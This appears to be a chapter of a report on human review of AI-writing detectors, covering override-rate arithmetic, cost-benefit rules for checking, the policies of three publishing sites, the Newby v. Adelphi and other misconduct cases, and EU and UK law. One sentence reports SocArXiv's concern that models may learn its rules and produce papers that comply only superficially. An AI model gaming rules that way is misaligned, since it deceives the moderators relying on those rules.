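Accountability helps only with errors that people are able to find. In the flight simulator, anyone who looked at the gauges could find the right answer. Some errors in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment were much harder to recognise, and a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Holding a reviewer responsible for false flags without giving them access to drafts would be unfair and ineffective, and would shift the blame downwards, as Green describes.

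### What a real review requires

A reviewer needs enough time, evidence beyond the tool's output, the skill to interpret it, and the authority to disagree without penalty. The reviewer should also record a reason for the decision. An institution can look for signs that one of these conditions is missing.

| Condition | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Time | A reviewer has to close 40 cases in an afternoon |
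| Access to evidence | The reviewer sees the essay and the score but cannot ask for drafts |
| Competence | Nobody has tested the reviewer on cases with known answers |
| Authority | The reviewer needs a supervisor's approval to reject a flag but not to accept one |
| A written reason | The form asks for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the tool |

Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, and Green suggests that researchers evaluate this practice. It may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the tool the easier choice. The extra work of rejecting a figure had the same effect in the emissions experiment. Requiring a reason whether the reviewer agrees or overrides removes that imbalance.

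The reviewer's reason should refer to evidence in the particular case. A reason such as "The revision history shows four days of typing, and the student explained why they removed a section" lets a supervisor or an appeal panel see what the reviewer looked at. "The prose seems artificial" could appear in every file and only repeats the detector's verdict.

### Detecting rubber-stamping

Managers often measure how often reviewers overturn a tool's verdicts. A low rate might mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the tool is rarely wrong. If 2% of the verdicts are wrong, a perfect reviewer will overturn only that 2%.

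Let *e* be the share of the tool's verdicts that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers overturn, and *w* the share of correct verdicts that they overturn by mistake. The override rate is

*r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*

The same override rate can come from very different offices. In this invented example, two offices each review 1,000 verdicts and overturn 50.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
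| Wrong verdicts from the tool | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong verdicts overturned | 42 | 36 |
| Correct verdicts overturned | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 16 | 278 |

Reviewers in Office A catch 84% of the tool's errors, while those in Office B catch 12%. Both offices have a 5% override rate, so a manager who saw only that figure could not tell them apart.

A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either, as the judges who overrode release recommendations show. Green reports that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. Staff who know that managers are counting their overrides could satisfy such a rule by overturning a few verdicts at random.

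Time records can expose some reviews that did not happen. At 240 words a minute, an 1,800-word essay takes seven and a half minutes to read, so a reviewer who closes the case in two minutes has not read all of it, let alone the drafts. A longer time proves less, because the file may have been open on a screen without being read. A log of which documents the reviewer opened would be more informative.

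An institution can plant test cases to measure directly how often reviewers overturn false flags and uphold correct ones. It can ask volunteers to write essays under observation, attach false flags to some, and put them in the review queue with the volunteers' drafts. It should also plant AI-written essays with correct flags, or a reviewer who rejects every flag will get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are, and no test case should involve a student whom a mistake could harm.

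The results give *c* and *w*, and rearranging the equation then gives an estimate of how often the tool is wrong:

*e* = (*r* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*)

Suppose reviewers overturn 5% of real verdicts and 1% of the correct verdicts in the test. If they catch 80% of the planted errors, the tool is wrong about 5% of the time. If they catch only 10%, it is wrong about 44% of the time, and reviewers are missing most of its errors. The estimate assumes that planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones. The test also needs a reasonable number of planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

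### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *c* the share of such errors that a check would catch, *H* the harm that an uncaught error would do, and *K* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *K*

Suppose an online forum automatically labels posts "partly AI-written", and 5% of the labels are wrong. A moderator can check a post in 15 minutes, at a cost of $10, and would catch half the errors. A wrong label annoys the author and loses some readers, a harm the forum puts at $40. Each check therefore prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $40, or $1, of harm. This is less than the $10 the check costs, so the forum should publish the labels unchecked.

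The calculation changes when an author objects and supplies drafts. If disputed labels are wrong 40% of the time and the drafts let a moderator catch 90% of the errors, a check prevents $14.40 of harm on average, more than its $10 cost. Letting authors dispute labels therefore directs moderators' limited time to the cases where checking is most useful. This works less well if honest authors don't know they can dispute a label or give up before doing so.

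Suppose a university is considering expelling a student over an essay with a 10% chance of being human-written. An investigation with drafts and an interview takes 30 hours of staff time, costs $1,500 and would catch 70% of false flags. If a wrongful expulsion does $100,000 of harm, the investigation prevents $7,000 of that harm on average. The harm could easily be greater, since Newby's legal costs alone exceeded $100,000 even though he was not expelled. With these figures, an investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds about 2.1%, so even a flag that is 97% likely to be correct would justify one.

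A check can satisfy the rule and still be a poor choice. If a colleague rereads the essay for $50 and catches 5% of false flags, this prevents $500 of harm, a net gain of only $450, compared with $5,500 for the full investigation. The university should choose the check with the largest net gain, not the first one that pays for itself. It should also subtract the harm done when a check replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one, which may be considerable if the reviewer is less accurate than the tool.

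The rule justifies acting on many outputs without checking them, but the same person can reasonably skip the check for one task and always need it for another. Someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym or a list of films can usually see whether the answer is useful, and loses little if it is not. If a citation has a 5% chance of being invented and an invented one could lead to a $5,000 fine, a lawyer who spends $10 worth of time looking it up prevents about $250 of harm on average.

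An institution that stops checking every output should still check a random sample so that it can estimate *p*. It should also look for people whom the tool gets wrong repeatedly. A forum member whose style triggers the detector may get a false label on every post, which does much more harm than estimated for a single label. A university that counts only its own losses will check too little, because it pays for the investigation but the student suffers from a wrongful expulsion.

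### Three policies on AI-written submissions

In 2026 three websites that publish other people's writing adopted different ways of combining software with human judgement.

LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI, automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold for unlabelled AI text. Its March policy requires authors to put AI-generated text in labelled blocks, including text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited, but not text with light edits. The site used to treat established authors more leniently than new ones, but it now treats both similarly and has lowered the threshold.

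The site's earlier rule had made authors responsible for checking. It required anyone who used AI for writing help to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post, and to leave out any information they had not verified or did not understand. Another clause banned the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice came close to banning AI text, and moderators enforced it very inconsistently on established users.

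The moderators justify the new policy with TsviBT's argument that readers treat a text as its author's testimony. If someone asks why an author is so confident of a claim, the author should not have to admit that a model added it. The moderators also warn that a model's edits often change the meaning of a passage without the author noticing.

One author objected that the rule as written would cover several of his popular posts, because he dictates his drafts, has a model tidy them and then edits the result. Moderators replied that the detector would not have flagged those posts, and that they were fine if he stood behind every claim. He also proposed letting authors declare that they stand behind a text as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator answered that people, including respected users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true, but offered to consider individual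 requests before publication. These exchanges suggest that what is allowed depends in practice on the detector and the moderators' impressions, so authors cannot learn the actual limits from the written rule.

*A letter to the Editor*, posted on the site, complains that people who naturally write structured, balanced prose are more likely to be flagged. It says this inverts Blackstone's ratio, the principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The strength of this objection depends on the false-positive rate, which the policy announcement does not give. Recent tests of leading detectors suggest the rate could be low for ordinary human prose. A rejected author also loses far less than a convicted defendant, and can publish elsewhere. But a newcomer whose first post disappears may leave, and no one at the site would learn of the mistake.

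Automatic rejection also leaves a gap that the old rule covered. Text a person writes about facts found by a model does not count as AI output, so someone can repeat a chatbot's false claim in their own words and pass the detector. One commenter wanted authors to mark any facts from a model that they had not verified. Another replied that repeating unverified facts was ordinary bad research, which people could already do with a search engine.

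The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, automatically labels posts, but not comments, for AI writing. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing, but some disclosed uses that did not matter, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since July, the detector Pangram has scanned every post, and the site has assigned one of four results: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written".

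The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on Pangram's exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. Authors can see the label while a post is still a draft. Anyone who disagrees with it can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. The moderators describe labelling as a middle way between banning AI text and leaving readers to discover it.

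Critics had mostly attacked the earlier disclosure rule, but several of their points apply to the labels. Some said that a notice at the top leads readers to expect something bad, and that authors could adopt worse working methods to avoid the notice. One argued that who drafted the words matters less than whether someone checked the research. A supporter answered that readers can judge an argument for themselves but cannot see who wrote it, so they need to be told.

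The moderators call Pangram "remarkably accurate" in their own use, but they do not publish a test on posts of known origin. Previewing the label warns an honest author of a mistake before anyone else sees it, but it also lets another author reword AI text until the label disappears.

SocArXiv, an archive where social scientists post papers without peer review, requires human moderators to make the decisions. Its *AI Policy* (2026) states that moderators rely on their own perception, judgement and experience, "which we do not defer to automated systems". They can still consider a machine's result, since the policy allows assessment "by machine or by moderator perception" when they look for signs of worthless AI text.

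Philip Cohen, the archive's director, says the organisers wanted to express their humanity and avoid a technological arms race. They also wanted to protect volunteer moderators. They had paused submissions about AI topics for about three months because of the workload. Moderators can put a doubtful paper on hold and move on to others, and rejected authors can appeal through a form. Cohen promises to strive for fairness but not an "algorithmically pure policy".

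Human moderators can also flag papers wrongly. The archive's warning signs include many short sections, bullet points and grand theories, all of which appeared in people's writing long before chatbots existed. Nobody has measured how often moderators who rely on these signs are wrong. The policy also requires authors to disclose their use of AI, but moderators have little means of verifying what authors disclose. The archive admits in the policy that models may learn the rules and generate papers that comply with them only superficially.

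SocArXiv's best protection against false accusations is its rules that apply to papers "whether created by machines or not". Moderators can reject a superficial review of other people's theories, or an overview that contributes nothing new, without deciding whether a machine wrote it. An author who appeals can then argue about the paper's contents, which both sides can read.

| | LessWrong | EA Forum | SocArXiv |
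|---|---|---|---|
| What happens automatically | Rejection above a threshold | A label based on a score band | Nothing final |
| When a person decides | If the author contacts moderators | If the author disputes the label | Before acceptance or rejection |
| What an innocent author may lose | Publication on the site | Some readers' trust | Publication on the site |
| Main cost of the design | Mistakes that nobody reports | Labels that readers take as fact | Moderators' time |

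Under the rule for when to check, the EA Forum has the best case for acting before a person looks, because a wrong label does limited harm and moderators can correct it. LessWrong needs better evidence about its threshold, since its software can keep a post from appearing at all. SocArXiv has a person judge every paper, which is practical only while its volunteers can keep up. A university could use a detector as the EA Forum does, to decide which essays to look at, but it would still need the $1,500 investigation before expelling a student.

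## Who answers for the decision: reasons, appeals and law

Even careful reviewers are sometimes wrong, so a person harmed by a mistake needs to be able to find out who made the decision and why, and have it corrected. When a detector contributed to the decision, that requires a named decision-maker, reasons that someone else can test, and disclosure of the detector's result and error rates. The accused person also needs a chance to reply before the decision, an appeal to someone who took no part in it, and a remedy if the appeal succeeds.

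These protections depend on one another. A student who never sees the detector's report cannot question its error rate, and an appeal panel has nothing to test if the file contains a verdict without reasons. Decisions that do little harm when wrong need less procedure. On the EA Forum, for example, an author can dispute a label by email. A misconduct finding needs more because it stays on a student's record and can end a degree.

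### The moral crumple zone

Naming a decision-maker can also create a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the scapegoat to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. This person, usually the operator nearest the accident, had little control over the system, but takes the blame for the failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut, and much of the blame fell on them.

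A university puts its tutors in a similar position if it gives them 200 essays to mark in a week and a detector with no test results. If a tutor then reports an innocent student, disciplining the tutor protects the managers who bought the detector and set the workload.

But the person nearest a mistake sometimes deserves blame. Feldman could have looked up every case he cited. It seems fair to judge people by what they could have discovered with the time, evidence and authority they had. Managers would then answer for the choice of tool, its threshold and the workload, and whoever decides a case would answer for evidence they ignored. Vendors should answer for their advertising. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* reports that in 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the company Workado from claiming 98% accuracy for a detector that had scored about 53%.

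### Newby v. Adelphi

Neither of the two people who handled Newby's case at Adelphi seems to have considered himself the one who made the decision. Newby, who is autistic, belonged to a university programme that provides tutors and other support, and one of its tutors had helped him with the essay. He submitted it on 7 November 2024. On 20 November the professor asked him whether he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant with AI features. The professor reported that Newby said yes. According to Newsday, Newby says he answered that a tutor had helped him with grammar.

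The professor filed a violation report the same day. He cited Turnitin's score of 100% and added that the essay did not sound like Newby or any other college student. Newby replied at once with a written denial and the two detector results of 0%.

On 3 December the academic integrity officer notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible. The professor emailed Newby the next day to say he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision. Newby appealed on 5 December, complaining that he had not received an impartial hearing or the adviser he was due under Adelphi's rules. The same officer rejected the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found that the professor's evidence met their standards.

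Newby sued in July 2025 under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging the decisions of public bodies and some private institutions. Courts give private universities wide discretion in such cases, asking only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules.

Marber ruled on 28 January 2026 that Adelphi had done both. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, which left the finding and the refused appeal without a rational basis. She also found that Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser, that the officer had not considered the two conflicting detector results, and that letting him hear an appeal against his own decision made the right to appeal meaningless. Adelphi argued that the right to an adviser came from a code that did not govern plagiarism cases, but Marber found no such exemption in it. She ordered the university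 to clear Newby's record and cancel the sanction. Newby had also asked for a tuition refund and his costs, but she did not order either.

The email is weak evidence about who wrote the essay, because the professor didn't say in it that he had changed his mind. It is much better evidence that nobody had taken a fresh look at the case. Marber criticised the officer for ignoring the conflicting results, which he might have been entitled to reject if he had explained why. She did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is reliable, whether the other two detectors were right, or whether a university may use such tools.

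Several reports overstated the ruling. CBS News reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* quotes the judge as calling the allegations "completely false", but Newsday's article attributes those words to Newby. GradPilot points out that some outlets also called it a federal case. New York's Supreme Court is a state trial court despite its name, and Marber's decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

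### Rulings against students

Five days after the Newby ruling, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student accused of using AI in an exam that forbade it. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the university's panel relied on inconsistencies in Yang's testimony, missing citations, irrelevant sources and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and not on AI-detection evidence.

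Yang received far more process than Newby. He had months of notice, submitted a 35-page defence, and had an advocate who could question witnesses at a formal hearing. A vice provost then heard his appeal. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) reports that a federal court had already dismissed a separate lawsuit in October 2025, holding that these procedures satisfied due process. The court also held that he had sued too early, because he had not exhausted his remedies under state law.

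The Minnesota decisions do not establish that the graders' method was sound. Most readers in the studies were poor at recognizing AI text, and two exam answers may be similar because they respond to the same question. LCW reports that the graders also found passages that matched ChatGPT's output exactly, which is stronger evidence if the passages were long and distinctive. The state court reviewed only whether substantial evidence supported the finding, so it did not have to decide whether Yang had used AI.

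A Dubai court decided a misconduct case on evidence that anyone could look up. A master's student in law argued that AI detectors are too unreliable to prove misconduct, but a court-appointed expert had found invented judgments and false references in his thesis. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that the Court of Cassation upheld his dismissal on 29 October 2026. The court held that doubts about detectors did not undo the other evidence.

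Invented sources also counted against a pupil at Hingham High School in Massachusetts. His teacher ran his history project through three detectors, and all three flagged large parts of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Court Backs School in AI Cheating Case*. The Decoder's *US court ruling backs schools' right to penalize students for AI cheating* adds that the project cited books that do not exist, one of them by a "Jane Doe". A federal court sided with the school, though only on a preliminary record.

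The difference in procedure explains Newby's win and Yang's loss better than the type of question in dispute does. Plagiarism Today suggests that Newby won because his case depended on a question of fact, whether he had used AI, while courts usually leave schools to judge what counts as misconduct. But Yang also denied using AI. A court that reviews procedure can catch a university that ignored a student's evidence, but may leave a wrong finding in place if the university reached it fairly.

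In another case, which remains open, a Yale student suspended over an exam argues that the detector GPTZero is biased against non-native English speakers. In May 2025 a judge refused to order his immediate reinstatement (Steele, *No Instant Relief For Yale Student Accused Of AI Cheating*, 2025). Yale asked him twice for the Word file behind the PDF he had submitted (eDiscovery Today, *Yale AI-Cheating Dispute*, 2026). That file could hold evidence that does not depend on the detector.

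Going to court costs more than most students can pay. Newby spent over a year and a six-figure sum getting one violation and a workshop removed from his record. A University of Michigan student who says staff mistook traits of her disability for AI writing must sue under her own name, because the judge did not accept that damage to her reputation justified anonymity (Reason, *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use*, 2026). An internal appeal is quicker and more private. In October 2026, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown used one to overturn an F for alleged AI use (Wallace, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, 2026).

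### The Independent Adjudicator's cases

Students in England and Wales can also complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), an ombudsman for higher education, after their university has finished its own procedures. In July 2025 the OIA published summaries of six complaints about AI, five of them from students whom a university had accused of using AI. The OIA upheld two of these five, partly upheld one and rejected one, and the university settled the other. The OIA chose which cases to publish, so these outcomes don't show how often such complaints succeed.

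One complaint in OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* came from an autistic student who had received a zero. The panel had not relied on the detector alone, since it had also read the essay and compared it with the student's other work. But it had not shared all of that evidence with the student or properly considered their planning notes, and it did not explain its decision in enough detail. The student also pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had then accepted as the student's own work. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

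In the other complaint that the OIA upheld, the university called an international student to a viva (an oral examination) without first sharing any of its evidence. The examiners tested the student's knowledge of the subject but did not ask how the student had worked on the assignment. The university then treated a poor performance as proof.

In another case, the panel recorded that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA found from a transcript that the student had mentioned only using Google to find synonyms. The university also had not asked for notes and drafts, which its own procedures required, or considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. A separate finding that the student had received too much help from someone else still stood.

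The settled case involved invented references, like the one in Dubai. The student blamed poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it did not accept this explanation, and the university offered to start again. A university that treats an invented reference as proof of AI writing still has to respond to the student's explanation. The complaint the OIA rejected was simpler, because the student had told the examiners about using AI but had not declared it.

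In the sixth complaint, an MBA student said that a detector had identified part of a marker's feedback as AI-written. The OIA held that the university could reasonably give more weight to the marker's account of how they had worked than to the detector's result. Universities should be ready to apply the same reasoning to a student who gives a credible account of writing an essay.

The OIA's *Casework note* turns these cases into guidance. The burden of proof is on the university. Staff should give the student all the relevant evidence, including any detector report, and weigh the software's limitations. They should also give reasons for the finding, explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough, and keep accurate records. The note does not explicitly require universities to disclose error rates, but it is hard to see how a panel could weigh a detector's limitations without them.

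### What lawyers answer for

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. The rule predates chatbots and applies equally whether a false citation came from a model, a junior colleague or an old textbook. Lawyers therefore cannot excuse a false citation by saying that software produced it, although correcting it honestly and promptly may reduce the penalty.

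One of the harshest results was the default judgment against Feldman's client in February 2026. Ohio suspended another lawyer who had cited invented cases, partly for other ethics violations. In a lawsuit by student activists against Barnard College and Columbia University, a judge reprimanded a lawyer for citing invented cases, according to The College Fix's *Pro-Palestinian student activists use bogus A.I.-generated cases* (2026).

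In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure they do. This reduces the risk of a moral crumple zone, because a firm that gives its juniors a chatbot and an impossible deadline cannot leave them to take all the blame.

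### Why relying on a detector has carried a lighter duty

A lawyer who cites an invented case can be fined by a judge, and the opposing side has a strong reason to look the case up. A professor who reports a student because of a false AI-detector flag usually faces neither a fine nor an opponent like that. The student may have no adviser and may not have seen the detector's report, and courts are reluctant to second-guess universities.

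A better reason for part of the difference is that a professor's report is supposed to begin an investigation, and people should be able to report a reasonable suspicion before they can prove it. This justifies a lighter duty for the person who reports than for the person who decides. At Adelphi, the report became the finding, and nobody took on the heavier duty.

A detector's flag is much harder to verify than a citation, so professors could not follow a rule that required them to confirm every flag conclusively. A workable duty would be to disclose the flag and its error rates, look for independent evidence, and drop the allegation if that evidence does not make it more likely than not to be true.

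The law firm Steptoe advises universities to treat a detector's flag as a lead to follow up with the student, and to let students challenge the detector's reliability at a hearing. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) recommends that someone who took no part in the original decision hear any appeal.

The law has changed less. Marber's order bound Adelphi but imposed nothing on the professor or the officer personally. According to GradPilot, the US Department of Education warned in late 2024 guidance that using a detector with a high error rate for non-native speakers could lead to a discrimination investigation, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025. Archer & Greiner's *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* says that courts have not settled how much liability a university bears when it punishes someone because of a flawed algorithm.

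### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and override its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

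The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match could do the most harm. Two people who compare the same pair of photographs may also make the same mistake, as the crews in the flight simulator did.

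These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include several in education.

It is unclear whether that list covers AI detectors. It includes systems for detecting "prohibited behaviour of students during tests", which could easily describe a detector that a university runs on exam answers, but fits an essay written at home less well. The list also includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and a detector that leads to a mark of zero comes close to doing that. But a vendor could reply that its product evaluates who wrote the text, not what the student learned. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, if they pose no significant risk. A university that acts on flags almost automatically would struggle to rely on that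 exemption.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and decisions authorised by law. If the decision is based on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

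An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that only the lenders made decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would be left without an explanation, since the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

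The relationship between a detector's vendor and a university is similar. If staff nearly always punish a student after a flag, the student could argue that the flag was the real decision, even if a staff member signed the letter. An expulsion would surely count as a significant effect. But the judgment concerned credit scores based on personal data, so a court would have to decide whether its reasoning extends to a score for one essay.

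The judgment does not bind British courts, because it came after Brexit. Britain has also replaced Article 22 with its own rules, which depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A tutor's involvement is clearly meaningful if they open the drafts and interview the student, but probably not if they click "confirm" on 40 flags in an afternoon.

### The presumption that computers work

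English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the machine had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it seemed a needless burden for ordinary records. The common-law presumption then applied instead.

The Post Office scandal showed how much harm the presumption can do. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, reported shortfalls at branches, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved its data. Many defendants said the software was wrong, but the Post Office and the software's supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that could have proved it. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament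 quashed hundreds more by legislation in 2024. The Ministry of Justice began to reconsider the presumption with a call for evidence in January 2025.

The presumption would do little for a university even if it applied to misconduct panels, because a detector can run properly and still give a false verdict. Horizon's false shortfalls were malfunctions, but a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can flag an innocent student while working as its developers intended. A panel that asks a student to prove that the detector failed also repeats the unfairness of the Horizon trials, because the student has no access to the detector's test results or code.

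### A model decision record

A written record lets a student, an appeal panel or an ombudsman test a decision without guessing at the reasons. The record below is for the invented case of the Portuguese-speaking student's history essay.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Dr Peter Lindqvist, panel chair, who did not teach the student or report the essay |
| Allegations | AI wrote some or all of the essay; the student cited a work without reading it |
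| Rules | No AI-written text; no rule on translation software; students must read every work they cite |
| Tool | Detector's name, version 4.2, the university's usual threshold, run on 3 March |
| Result | Flagged |
| Error rates | 1% false positives, 15% false negatives, in the university's own test |
| Limits of that test | Too few essays by Portuguese speakers to give them a separate rate |
| Meaning of the flag | 90% likely to be correct before other evidence, if AI wrote 10% of essays |
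| Disclosure | Student received the detector report, error rates and all other evidence on 10 March |
| Reply | In writing on 17 March; in person, with an adviser, on 20 March |
| Independent evidence | Revision history, dated notes in Portuguese, interview |
| Evidence excluded | Second marker's opinion, because the marker knew about the flag |
| Finding on AI writing | Not proven: four days of typing and the earlier notes support the student's account |
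| Finding on the reference | Proven: the work does not exist, and the student admits not looking for it |
| Penalty | Written warning; informal advice would leave an admitted breach unrecorded |
| Correction | Essay marked on its merits; AI allegation removed from the student's file |
| Appeal | To Dr Ruth Haddow, who has had no part in the case, by 17 April |
| Remedy if the appeal succeeds | Warning removed, and everyone who received it told in writing |
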